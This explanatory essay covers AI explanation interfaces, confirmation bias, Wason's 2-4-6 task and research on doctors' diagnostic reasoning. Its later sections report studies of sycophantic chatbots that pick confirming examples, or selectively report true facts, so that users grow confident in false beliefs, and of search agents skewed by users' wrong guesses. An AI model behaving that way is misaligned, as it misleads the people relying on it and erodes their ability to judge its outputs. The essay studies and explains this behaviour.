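# Explanation interfaces built on theories of human reasoning, and the risk of confirmation bias

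## What explanation interfaces do, and how hypothesis testing can go wrong

An explanation interface is the part of an AI system that shows users why it gave an output, or what evidence bears on their question. Designers add these interfaces to systems that advise on diagnoses, loans and criminal justice, hoping that users who see the reasons will know when to follow the advice and when to overrule it. Some designers use theories about how people form and test hypotheses to choose which explanations to show. Psychologists have found that people testing hypotheses often show confirmation bias, which means they seek, interpret or weigh evidence in a way that unduly favours a hypothesis they already hold.

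A doctor in an intensive care unit suspects that a patient is in shock, a dangerous state in which too little blood reaches the organs. An AI system also predicts shock, and it lists low blood pressure and low oxygen saturation as the findings behind its prediction. In *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) show a similar screen from a diagnostic tool they built. Both findings are true of the patient, and both support what the doctor already suspected. Whether she has learned anything about the patient depends on what the list leaves out, such as how many patients without shock have the same two findings and whether anything in the chart suggests a different diagnosis.

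### Four kinds of explanation

Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveys the kinds of explanation that researchers have tried out on users. Four of them are common enough to need names, and each could appear on the doctor's screen (the details here are invented):

- A feature attribution scores how much each input pushed the AI towards or away from an output. Low blood pressure pushed the prediction strongly towards shock, low oxygen saturation pushed it a little further, and a normal temperature pulled it back.
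- A counterfactual explanation gives the inputs that would have to differ for the output to change. With a systolic pressure of 110 instead of 80, the system would not have predicted shock.
- Similar cases are earlier patients who resemble this one. The screen shows three people with nearly the same vital signs, all of whom had shock.
- Stated confidence is the probability that the system attaches to its own output, here 85 per cent.

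Ma concedes in the survey that stated confidence does not directly explain how or why the system reached its prediction, though it may help a user decide whether to rely on it. Ma also notes that methods that retrieve similar cases generally search only training cases with the same label as the case they are explaining. So the doctor sees three patients with shock, but none who had the same vital signs and turned out to have something else.

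A more basic mistake is to confuse an explanation of the model with evidence about the patient. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) points out that the user of a decision aid is trying to explain both the patient's symptoms, where the candidate explanations are diseases, and the machine's output, where the candidates are facts about how the machine works. The four kinds of explanation above mostly serve the second purpose. For example, it can be true that low blood pressure drove a model's prediction of shock even if low blood pressure is not good evidence of shock. The mistake is very easy to make, particularly when the model agrees with you.

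### Peirce's inferences and Popper's method

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the word "abduction", used a bag of beans to distinguish three kinds of inference, an example that nLab's *abductive reasoning* sets out. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If all the beans in this bag are white and these beans are from the bag, then these beans must be white. Induction goes from cases to a rule. If these beans are from the bag and they are white, then probably all the beans in the bag are white. Abduction starts from an observation and proposes something that would explain it, as the doctor's first suspicion does. If these beans are white and all the beans in that bag are white, then perhaps these beans came from that bag, though they may have come from somewhere else.

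Philosophers now mostly use "abduction" for something stronger than Peirce did: "inference to the best explanation", in which the reasoner compares candidate explanations and settles on the best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, he used abduction to supply hypotheses, deduction to derive testable consequences from them, and induction to reach a verdict. His schema for abduction concludes only that there is "reason to suspect" the hypothesis. Wang and colleagues use the modern sense, while Miller uses the term for both forming hypotheses and judging how likely they are. On Peirce's account, however, a doctor who thinks of shock and sees that it would explain a patient's low blood pressure has not yet tested that hypothesis.

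The hypothetico-deductive method puts a test after the guess. Medical teachers commonly use it, and Wang and colleagues, who credit it to the philosopher Karl Popper, give it four steps:

1. Observe something that needs explaining.
2. Form a hypothesis.
3. Deduce what else one should observe if the hypothesis is true.
4. Run tests, or look for further observations, that could show the hypothesis to be false.

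This summarizes Popper adequately except at the second step, which Wang and colleagues describe as an induction from observations. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) rejects induction and holds that there is no logical method of having new ideas, so logic applies only once somebody has put an idea forward. His own list of four also differs. It covers a theory's internal consistency, whether it has the form of an empirical theory, how it compares with other theories, and how its predictions fare in practice. Only the last corresponds to Wang and colleagues' steps 3 and 4.

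He says the tester should pick predictions that do not follow from the currently accepted theory, and above all those that it contradicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that evidence in favour of almost any theory is easy to find, so a success should count only when the prediction was risky. On the ward, the doctor should ask what a diagnosis of shock predicts that the next most plausible diagnosis does not. If that prediction holds, the hypothesis has only survived for now.

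Popper's method prescribes how hypotheses should be tested. He likens its rules to the rules of chess and keeps the logic of testing strictly separate from the psychology of how people form their ideas. Experiments in which people make no attempt to refute their guesses therefore do not count against his method. More important for a designer, modelling an interface on the method does not ensure that its users will reason that way.

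### Confirmation bias and where it enters

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a long review of the psychological literature, describes the bias as mostly unwitting. Psychologists study people who build a one-sided case while believing that they are weighing the evidence, unlike a prosecutor, who does so knowingly as part of the job. These people need not want the hypothesis to be true, since the bias also appears in experiments where participants have nothing at stake.

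Confirmation bias can enter at three points, which roughly follow Nickerson's headings. One is the choice of hypotheses. A doctor who considers only shock cannot count a finding as evidence for a clot in the lung. Even if she knows that other diagnoses exist, she may never ask whether the finding makes them more or less likely.

Hypothesis testing can also go wrong in the choice of tests. Jerome Bruner and colleagues found in 1956 that people trying to discover a concept often tested their guess only on examples that fitted it. If the concept is "small circle" and the guess is "small red circle", someone who tries only small red circles will hear "yes" every time and never find out that yellow ones count too. The psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 experiment with number triplets produced the same pattern. Testing a case where the hypothesis predicts "yes" is called a positive test, and it is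 not in itself a bias. If the guess had been "red things", a positive test on a large red square would have shown immediately that it was wrong. Positive tests fail to reveal the error when the guess is narrower than the truth, and the person guessing usually cannot tell whether it is.

Third, when people weigh evidence they already have, they tend to discredit findings against a theory they favour or explain them away. In a 1989 study reported by Nickerson, Deanna Kuhn gave children and young adults evidence that conflicted with theories they favoured. Some failed to acknowledge the conflict. Others interpreted identical evidence differently depending on whether they liked the theory, and were later likely to remember the evidence as fitting the theory better than it had. The doctor would make the same mistake by dismissing a normal blood test as a laboratory error because it does not fit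 a diagnosis of shock.

Two other errors look similar on a ward. Anchoring, in the narrow sense, is the pull of a starting value. For example, a doctor who would have put the risk of shock at 40 per cent sees "85 per cent" and says 70, without having looked for or reread any findings. Wang and colleagues also use the word for fixing on an early diagnosis, which overlaps with considering too few hypotheses. Automation bias is trusting the machine because it is a machine, which a doctor can do without having had any prior opinion.

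Either error can lead to over-reliance, which means agreeing with the AI when it is wrong. Under-reliance means disagreeing with it when it is right. Neither term specifies a cause, and confirmation bias can produce either result. Suppose a doctor already suspects shock and accepts the AI's mistaken prediction of it. She has over-relied, perhaps because the prediction matched her suspicion or perhaps because she trusts computers. If the patient does have shock, but the doctor came in convinced of pneumonia and finds reasons to reject the AI's correct prediction, she has under-relied. Her prior belief may again be the cause, although Miller notes that researchers often attribute under-reliance to an aversion to algorithms. To distinguish these causes, a study must record what the user thought before the prediction appeared, as well as whether the user agreed with it.

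### A standard for "undue"

To call a preference for one's own hypothesis undue, one needs some account of how much the evidence should have moved it. Bayes' rule supplies one. In its odds form, for a hypothesis H and a finding D,

$$\frac{P(H \mid D)}{P(\text{not } H \mid D)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(D \mid H)}{P(D \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds of the hypothesis before the finding by this ratio gives the odds after it. The logarithm of the ratio is the weight of evidence, which is positive when the finding supports the hypothesis and negative when it counts against it.

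Some invented numbers show what this does. Say one in five patients like this one has shock, so the odds are 1 to 4. Low blood pressure occurs in 90 per cent of patients with shock and 30 per cent of those without, a likelihood ratio of 3, and the odds rise to 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. Low oxygen saturation occurs in 60 per cent of both groups. Its likelihood ratio is 1, its weight of evidence is zero, and the probability stays at 43 per cent, even though low oxygen fits shock perfectly well. Now the doctor orders a lactate test, and the result is normal, as it is for 10 per cent of patients with shock and 60 per cent of the others. The ratio is one sixth, the odds fall to 1 to 8, and the probability of shock is about 11 per cent. (Multiplying ratios like this assumes that, within each group, the findings occur independently, which real vital signs often do not.)

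A doctor who counts low oxygen as a second point for shock has considered only how often it occurs in patients with shock, and not how often it occurs in patients without it. Nickerson reports that people often do this, and that Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth-Marom thought it explained much of what other psychologists had called confirmation bias. If they are right, much of the problem is that people leave out this comparison, not that they favour their own hypothesis. The feature attribution on the screen does not supply the comparison either. Its score for low oxygen measures how much that input changed one model's output, which may not match how well low oxygen distinguishes patients with shock from those without it.

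Under Bayes' rule, staying confident despite contrary evidence is not always bias. A doctor with good prior reasons to suspect shock may stay fairly confident after one weak finding against it, because her prior odds already include those reasons. She goes wrong if she counts them again by discounting the likelihood ratio of any finding she dislikes. Bayes' rule differs from Popper's standard, because Popper denied that passing tests could make a theory even probable. But both favor testing a prediction that the diagnosis of shock implies and rival diagnoses contradict. The result of such a test will have a likelihood ratio far from 1.

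### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists often explain such errors with a dual-process account, in which fast, automatic thinking supplies a first answer and slow, analytical thinking may or may not check it. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* defends a version of this account against its critics. Wang and colleagues treat the hypothetico-deductive method as slow thinking and confirmation bias as interference from fast thinking. Miller objects to the apparent implication that an interface should slow people down. Experts often find good answers quickly by intuition, and he cites a study of gastroenterology diagnoses in which intuition outperformed hypothetico-deductive reasoning. He adds that many famous biases come from experiments in which people make a single judgement from a written description, and that these biases weaken when people can practise and get feedback. *Conditions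 for intuitive expertise* (2009), an attempt by the two opposing camps to find common ground, argues that the quality of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. An intensive care doctor who sees shock every week and soon learns whether she was right may meet both conditions for shock, but probably not for a disease she has seen only twice.

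### The disputed claim

Wang and colleagues support both the view that reasoning from a hypothesis itself produces confirmation bias and the view that it does so only when the doctor doesn't try to refute the hypothesis. They warn against backward reasoning, in which a doctor starts from a hypothesis and looks for findings that match it, and recommend forward reasoning, from the findings to a hypothesis. Yet their remedy for confirmation bias includes the hypothetico-deductive method, which also starts from a hypothesis before looking for more evidence. Unlike backward reasoning, that method has the doctor look for evidence that could refute the hypothesis.

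Some evidence favours the second answer. Miller describes a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists by Jenny Rudolph. Trainees who fixed on an initial diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion early and then looked for evidence against it. But this is one study in one specialty, and it does not show that a typical doctor will look for such evidence. Nickerson's conclusion supports the first answer. He holds that once people have taken a position, their main purpose becomes defending it, however even-handed they were before. But he also reports an experiment in which people who had offered no reasons against their own view could give some when the experimenter asked.

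The two answers call for different screens. If forming a hypothesis early causes the error, the designer should keep the diagnosis off the screen until the doctor has reviewed the findings. If the error comes from not trying to refute the hypothesis, the doctor can start from shock or any other diagnosis, but the screen has to show her the normal lactate, which counts against shock.

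## The 2-4-6 task: testing a guess, alone and with a chatbot

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. To find the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and he told them only whether each set fitted. They kept a record of every answer, so they did not have to rely on memory. When a student felt "highly confident" of the rule, they announced it, and if it was wrong, Wason said so and they carried on. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) reports that six students got it right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced a rule.

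The most common wrong first guess was that the numbers go up by two. Say a student with this guess tries 8-10-12 and then 100-102-104, and both fit. She feels surer, but she would have heard "yes" both times even if the rule was "any rising numbers", because any triple that rises by two also rises. Between those two rules, the likelihood ratio of each answer is 1. Then she tries 1-2-3, which should fail if her guess is right, and hears "yes", which shows that her guess is wrong. A "no" would not have shown this, because her guess predicted it. Similarly, if she tries 6-4-2 and hears "no", she learns something about the rule, but the answer is still consistent with "rising by two".

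One of Wason's real participants, a 19-year-old in her first year, took longer. She tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, and announced that the rule was to add two each time. After hearing that this was wrong, she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99, and announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. Her next two announcements more or less restated this rule. It took her 17 minutes to try a triple with unequal steps, 1-4-9, and she then found the correct rule.

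The students who were right first time tried eight triples on average before announcing a rule, while those who were wrong first time tried fewer than four. The successful students also tried far more triples that broke the patterns they had given as their reasons. Students did not always abandon a rule when told it was wrong, since in more than half of the cases their next triple still fitted it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which gives the same task to language models, reports that 21 of the 29 students eventually found the rule, so their main mistake was announcing too soon. Wason's instructions may have contributed, because he asked students to use as few triples as they could. He also acknowledged that people used to number-series puzzles might expect 2-4-6 to have only one right answer.

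### When a positive test can refute

Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a problem does not look scientific. Klayman and Ha's reply, *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987), changed how psychologists read his experiment. They agree that people mostly run positive tests but dispute that this amounts to avoiding refutation. Whether a positive test can refute a guess depends on how the guess overlaps with the true rule.

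Keep the guess "numbers rising by two", but suppose the rule is now "even numbers rising by two". The student tries 1-3-5. This is a positive test, since her guess predicts "yes", and the answer is "no", which sinks the guess. Had she followed the usual advice and tried triples that break her guess, such as 1-2-3 or 2-4-7, she would have heard "no" every time and never found her mistake. A test where the guess predicts "no" is a negative test, and for a guess of "rising by two" the possibilities are these:

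| True rule | Positive tests | Negative tests |
|---|---|---|
| Any rising numbers | Cannot refute: the answer is always "yes" | 1-2-3 gets "yes" and refutes |
| Three even numbers | 1-3-5 gets "no" and refutes | 4-6-2 gets "yes" and refutes |
| Even numbers rising by two | 1-3-5 gets "no" and refutes | Cannot refute: the answer is always "no" |
| Numbers rising by two | The guess is right, so the answer is always "yes" | The guess is right, so the answer is always "no" |

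Wason's rule belongs in the top row, and Klayman and Ha point out that he designed the task that way to expose the danger. They then ask which kind of test is the better bet for someone who does not know which row she is in. Let *p* be the share of all cases that have the property she is trying to predict, and suppose her guess is about the right size, meaning that it picks out the same share. It follows from their equations that

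$$\frac{P(\text{a positive test refutes})}{P(\text{a negative test refutes})} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

When something occurs in fewer than half of cases, a positive test is more likely than a negative one to refute a hypothesis about it. Suppose a disease affects 100 people in 10,000, and a hypothesis about risk factors also picks out 100 people, of whom 60 have the disease (my numbers are only illustrative). Examining someone the hypothesis picks out has a 40 per cent chance of revealing an error, because 40 of those 100 people are healthy. The other 9,900 people include 40 patients whom the hypothesis missed, so examining one of them reveals an error only 0.4 per cent of the time. The positive test is therefore 99 times as likely to refute the hypothesis. Klayman and Ha think that most real hypotheses concern minorities like this. Wason's rule does too, in a way, because only about one triple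 in six is in rising order, but "rising by two" covers far fewer triples than the rule does, so the formula no longer applies.

The charge of bias still partly holds. Klayman and Ha describe the positive test as a default that people fall back on when they lack specific information or have too much to keep track of, rather than a strategy they choose by working out which test suits the problem. People keep using it in tasks like Wason's, where it cannot expose the error. It also leads them to read too much into a "yes". In experiments on judging personality, people who had to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert often asked what the stranger would do to liven up a party, a question that introverts and extroverts answer similarly. It is reasonable to look for something an extrovert would do, but these people chose a question whose answer cannot distinguish the two. The doctor who counts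 low oxygen as further support for shock makes the same error.

### Asking people to refute themselves

Telling people to try to break their guess might keep them from stopping too early, but it had mixed results in the 1980s. Ryan Tweney and colleagues found that the instruction changed which triples people tried but didn't help more of them find the rule. Michael and Margaret Gorman later found that it did help. Klayman and Ha add that people test more widely without being told to when they have plenty of tests and no pressure to answer quickly.

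A change in the labels worked much better. Tweney's group kept Wason's rule, but instead of answering "yes" or "no" they called every rising triple a DAX and every other triple a MED. According to Klayman and Ha, success improved greatly even though participants ran fewer negative tests than usual. Participants treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and ran positive tests of both. Someone who believes that a DAX rises by two may suspect that a MED has uneven steps and try 1-2-7, expecting a MED. The answer is DAX, which refutes her guess about DAX even though she was looking for support for her guess about MED. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* remarks that solving the problem does not strictly require trying to disconfirm one's guesses.

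This is encouraging for designers, since people needed a second hypothesis worth testing in its own right and did not have to get better at trying to disprove their own guesses.

### When a chatbot picks the examples

An AI assistant could in principle supply the triples that its user fails to think of, but language models do not reliably produce such triples even when they play the game themselves. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), an analysis of 1,200 rule-discovery games, models that ran a larger share of positive tests were less likely to find the rule. The paper labels that share "confirmation bias", although Klayman and Ha argue that positive testing is not necessarily a sign of bias. A human user adds the problem of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with what the user believes or seems to believe, often at the expense of the truth.

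Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, adapted Wason's task to study this. The 557 participants, recruited online, played with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The rule was now "all three numbers must be even". Everyone saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. Then the chatbot, not the participant, produced another triple, and the participant guessed and rated again. There were three rounds, so people saw only two new triples before their final guess.

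The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its triples. The confirming version picked triples that fitted both the participant's guess and the true rule, such as 8-10-12 for "increases by 2". The disconfirming version picked triples that fitted the rule but not the guess, such as 2-8-14. Another version worked through a list of random even numbers, regardless of the guess. The default version had no instructions about which triples to choose.

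| How the chatbot chose triples | Found the rule | Mean change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth group had a chatbot that praised their thinking but had no instructions about triples, and 11.8 per cent of them found the rule.

Without special instructions, the chatbot helped its users no more than one told to confirm their guesses, and it left them more confident. Participants who failed to find the rule with a chatbot that sought to confirm their guess gained 10.5 points of confidence on average. Most people given random triples also failed to find the rule, but those who failed knew they had not found it.

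The result is also more striking because, unlike in Wason's task, positive tests could easily have refuted the guess. The guess "increases by 2" and the rule "all even" only partly overlap, as in the second row of the earlier table, so a participant who asked about 1-3-5 would have heard "no" and dropped the guess. But participants could not ask about triples, and the confirming chatbot showed only ones that fitted both the guess and the rule. This made the guess look as secure as the ones in Wason's experiment.

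Surprisingly, random triples did better than triples chosen to refute the participant's guess. This is probably because 2-8-14 breaks "increases by 2" but still rises in equal steps, so the participant can switch to a slightly different guess. A random triple such as 48-12-90 (my example) rules out both ideas at once. Batista and Griffiths did not test this explanation. If it is right, a counterexample aimed at the user's guess may not rule out similar guesses, and evidence picked without regard to the guess may be more useful.

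Some of the comparisons are weaker than they look in the table. The difference in discovery between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots was not statistically significant. The paper also reports that the default and confirming chatbots were equivalent, but for discovery it counts any difference of less than about 12 percentage points as equivalent, which is a wide margin when both rates are under 10 per cent. Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1 per cent of the random group giving no final confidence rating, against 1.8 per cent of the confirming group. This could distort the confidence figures, but it is unlikely to explain the gap in discovery between random triples and the default chatbot, which remains when the dropouts are counted as failures.

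### Why a rational user is misled

Batista and Griffiths argue that even an unbiased user, one who follows Bayes' rule perfectly, will be misled if the chatbot picks examples to fit her guess and she assumes they are a fair sample.

Suppose that after seeing 2-4-6 she gives 60 per cent to "even numbers rising by two" (the narrow rule) and 40 per cent to "any even numbers" (the broad rule). Every example of the narrow rule rises by two, and suppose one in ten examples of the broad rule does too. She names the narrow rule and the chatbot gives her 8-10-12. She treats this as a random example and applies a likelihood ratio of 10, so her odds go from 3 to 2 to 15 to 1, and she is about 94 per cent sure. But a chatbot that fits its examples to her guess would have given her a triple like that whichever rule was true, so the correct ratio is 1 and she should have stayed at 60 per cent.

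If 100 such users name each rule in proportion to how strongly they believe it, 60 name the narrow rule and end up 94 per cent sure of it. The other 40 name the broad rule, so the chatbot fits its examples to that rule instead. Of these 40, 36 see a triple that rules out the narrow rule, while four happen to see one that rises by two and also end up 94 per cent sure of the narrow rule. Nearly everyone is more certain, but the group as a whole has learned nothing, because its average belief in the narrow rule is still 60 per cent.

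Batista and Griffiths prove this in general. Write $d_0$ for the evidence the user starts with, $h^*$ for the rule she names and $d_1$ for the example the chatbot picks to fit it. Her average belief in any rule $h$ afterwards is

$$\int \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\,p(h' \mid d_0)} \left[\sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\,p(h^* \mid d_0)\right] dd_1 = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The fraction is the user's belief in $h$ after she applies Bayes' rule. The square brackets hold the probability that the chatbot produces that example, which equals the denominator, so the two cancel. The examples appear exactly as often as the user's own beliefs predict, so they cannot correct those beliefs. Examples drawn from the real world do not depend on her guess, and as they accumulate, her belief shifts toward the rule whose predictions come closest to the truth.

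The proof depends on its assumption about how users choose which rule to name. If all 100 users instead named whichever rule they thought more likely, they would all finish 94 per cent sure of the narrow rule, a worse result than under the proof's assumption. The chatbot in the experiment also gave more truthful evidence than the one in the proof, because its triples had to fit the true rule as well as the guess.

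A chatbot that is honest in this way can still reinforce a false belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a chatbot that hears the user's opinion in each round and then reports whichever finding, true or false, will most increase her belief in it. Restricting the chatbot to true findings or warning the user about flattery lowers the risk that she becomes dangerously confident of something false, but neither removes it. The Decoder, a technology news site, explains that the chatbot can still choose which truths to report. The paper presents this result, which concerns idealized users, as an upper limit on how well real people might resist.

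Some evidence from real users suggests that the selection of facts does more damage than the flattery. The psychologist Steve Rathje and colleagues tried to separate the two in an experiment described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. One-sided facts accounted for most of the increase in how extreme and certain people's attitudes became, while validation mainly affected how much they enjoyed the conversation. A chatbot without the compliments might therefore be less pleasant to use but almost as misleading.

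### One-sided questions

Batista and Griffiths's participants had to state their guess. In ordinary use, people often reveal theirs by how they phrase a question, and *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) suggests that they may not be aware of doing so. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) measured how often this happens. They asked 115 people in the United States to research a disputed topic, such as universal health care, before writing a short essay about it. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a chatbot built on GPT-4, with or without references to its sources. All the systems drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents.

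Coders who did not know which system a person had used then sorted the queries by whether they leaned towards or against that person's own view. "What are the benefits of giving federal funding to sanctuary cities?" counts as one-sided if it comes from someone who already favours the funding. Among people using the search engine, the share of queries leaning towards their own view was 1.5 percentage points higher than the share leaning against it. With the chatbot the gap was 15 points, and adding references made no real difference. People made about three and a half queries each, so the chatbot's 15-point gap is roughly half a query per person.

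The search engine's users were also selective, but at a later stage, when they clicked on an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that did not. Counting only queries therefore exaggerates how much more even-handed they were than the chatbot's users. The chatbot's users did not change their attitudes more or write more one-sided essays. But when given two new articles afterwards, they preferred the one that agreed with them by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for the search engine's users.

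In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave the chatbot an opinion. The excess of one-sided queries rose to 43 points when the chatbot shared the user's view, but was 12 points when it opposed that view, close to the 16 points for a neutral chatbot. The neutral group came from the first experiment, so the best comparison is between the agreeing and opposing chatbots, which differed by 31 points. An agreeable chatbot seems to make people ask for more agreement. An opposing one led to more balanced essays but did not get people to ask about the other side.

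Users were also poor at noticing when a chatbot was biased in their favor. They rated the agreeing chatbot as barely more biased than the neutral one, though they recognized that the opposing chatbot was biased against them. Rathje's participants likewise tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. A company that relied on complaints to find biased chatbots would probably fix the disagreeable ones instead of the sycophantic ones.

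Newer systems run searches for the user, and a wrong guess can skew those too. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested AI agents by giving them a wrong hypothesis before they searched an invented world with balanced sources for the right and wrong answers. Accuracy fell by as much as 43.5 percentage points, though the effect varied greatly between models. Some models' searches returned less of the contrary evidence, one model mostly failed to open it, and others opened it but still answered incorrectly. Correct hypotheses from users generally improved accuracy, so an agent that ignored its user's guesses would lose that benefit. The experiment cannot distinguish bias from trust in the user or flattery.

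Warning users does not seem to be enough. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that people whose searches were too narrow did little to correct their beliefs when prompted to account for this. People were more willing to change their minds when a modified search engine or chatbot returned broader results than they had asked for. Displaying evidence for each hypothesis takes this further, because users see the case for the alternatives without having to ask.

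## Doctors reasoning from findings and from hypotheses

Designers of clinical AI tools took much of their account of hypothesis testing from studies of how doctors diagnose. In the early 1970s, Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka asked doctors and students at Michigan State University to think aloud while examining people playing patients. They published a book on the work in 1978. A second group, at McMaster University in Canada, showed participants a video of their own consultation and asked what they had been thinking. According to *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005), both groups found that participants had several diagnoses in mind within minutes and spent the rest of the consultation gathering information for or against them.

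The researchers called this the hypothetico-deductive method, but it did not explain why some doctors are better than others, because the students did it too. Experts had better hypotheses, but they did not have more of them or form them earlier. The accuracy of the early hypotheses strongly predicted the final diagnosis. Success on one case was only weakly correlated with success on the next, typically at 0.1 to 0.3, which suggests that knowing the particular disease matters more than any general skill at testing hypotheses.

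Monteiro and Norman (2013), in *Diagnostic Reasoning*, explain early guessing as a way of coping with a small working memory, since one diagnosis is easier to keep in mind than a dozen separate findings. If so, telling doctors to hold off guessing deprives them of something they need. But a doctor can have an early diagnosis without testing it. In 1985 Christine McGuire, a researcher in medical education, doubted that these early labels were hypotheses at all. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* quotes her argument that a label that comes to mind within moments looks more like pattern matching.

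### Forward and backward reasoning

In the 1980s Vimla Patel and Guy Groen of McGill University proposed that experts and novices reason in different directions. *Data-Driven Hypothesis Generation in Clinical Research* summarizes the group's studies as showing that experts reason mostly forward, from the findings, and novices mostly backward, from a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues' advice to reason forward is based on this contrast.

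Much of the evidence comes from one written case, which Patel and Groen gave to seven cardiologists in 1986. A 27-year-old man arrives at the emergency room with fever, shaking chills, puncture wounds on one arm and a heart murmur. He briefly lost sight in one eye the day before, and he mentions that a cat bit him. The diagnosis is acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart, probably from a dirty needle. The cardiologists who diagnosed it correctly explained it by pure forward reasoning, from the findings to the diagnosis. The others tended to mix forward and backward reasoning, starting from a broad hypothesis and working down to the details in the text.

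*Domain Specificity and Knowledge Utilization In Diagnostic Explanation* (Patel, Arocha and Groen, 1987) describes how the researchers determined the direction of doctors' reasoning. Each doctor read the case, recalled as much of it as possible, explained the disease process behind it and then gave a diagnosis. The researchers broke the explanation into statements and drew them as a network of findings and hypotheses. A link from a finding (the puncture wounds) to a hypothesis (drug injection) counts as forward, and a link from that hypothesis to another finding (the fever) counts as backward.

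The doctors in these studies explained cases rather than thinking aloud while diagnosing a patient. Patel and colleagues asked for the diagnosis last, hoping that the explanation would still reflect how the doctor had solved the case. But a doctor who recognized endocarditis on first reading can present the findings in the order that leads to it, while one who is still unsure has to try a hypothesis and see how much of the case it explains. The direction of the links between findings and hypotheses may therefore reflect how well the doctor understood the case, without having helped the doctor reach the right diagnosis.

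The 1987 study also compared specialists rather than experts and novices. Its six cardiologists, six psychiatrists and six surgeons explained the familiar parts of the case forwards and either ignored the unfamiliar parts or explained them backwards. All six cardiologists accounted for the leaking heart valve, but only two of the psychiatrists did. One psychiatrist attributed the fever, the fast pulse and the bleeding in the eye to injected drugs and never mentioned the heart. However, *Medical expertise as a function of task difficulty* (Patel, Groen and Arocha, 1990) tested the same three specialties and reported no bias towards the doctors' own specialty. In its second experiment, clues that did not stand out led even doctors who got the diagnosis right to do some backward reasoning. That fits the idea that hard cases cause both backward reasoning and mistakes.

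Forward reasoning does not prevent confirmation bias either. Patel and colleagues describe an earlier study in which doctors read a case one segment at a time. Specialists found the right diagnosis early and then read the remaining findings as support for it, while doctors from other fields kept producing new hypotheses. This did the specialists no harm because their diagnosis was right, but if it had been wrong, the same way of reading would have been confirmation bias.

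### When researchers choose the strategy

Expertise, difficulty and direction of reasoning all vary together in these studies, so testing whether backward reasoning causes mistakes requires telling people which direction to use. Norman, Brooks and colleagues did this in *The Benefit of Diagnostic Hypotheses in Clinical Reasoning* (1999), with psychology undergraduates learning to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), the traces of the heart's electrical activity. The forward group listed every feature of the trace and then used a set of rules to reach a diagnosis. The backward group first tried to work out the diagnosis and then looked for features that supported it.

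Students who reasoned backward got 61.3 per cent correct, against 41.9 per cent for those who reasoned forward. Part of that gap came from memory, because the researchers took the ECG away from the forward group once they had listed the features. In a second experiment the forward group kept the ECG, and the backward group still did better, by 61.9 per cent to 49.4. The backward group was doing exactly what the theory warns against. But the students were novices reading a picture, where it may be hard to see a feature without some idea of what to look for, so the result may not carry over to a doctor working through a chart.

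Looking with a diagnosis in mind may help people notice real signs, but it may also make them see signs that are not there. Norman and Brooks report that when X-ray films came with a patient history suggesting disease, readers saw about 50 per cent more features, on normal films as well as abnormal ones.

In *Diagnostic reasoning strategies and diagnostic success*, Coderre, Mandin and colleagues (2003) recorded experts and non-experts thinking aloud about gastroenterology cases. The odds of a correct diagnosis were significantly higher when people used pattern recognition than when they used hypothetico-deductive reasoning, and Miller cites the study in favour of intuition. But the study found the same advantage for "scheme-inductive" reasoning, in which the doctor works down a decision tree from the presenting problem, such as fatigue, to particular diseases. *Students' educational needs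 for clinical reasoning in first clerkships* classes this as analytical thinking, though other writers disagree. On that classification, one deliberate method outperformed another, so the study does not show that intuition is better than analysis.

Expertise and the type of case each independently predicted success in Coderre and colleagues' regression, so the advantage was not simply that experts preferred the better strategies. But the participants chose their own strategy. Someone who recognizes a disease at once has little reason to test hypotheses and will usually be right, so doctors use hypothetico-deductive reasoning on the cases they find hard. Heemskerk, Norman and colleagues (2008), in *The effect of question format and task difficulty on reasoning strategies*, found that both difficulty and question format affected which strategy 13 residents (doctors in specialist training) used.

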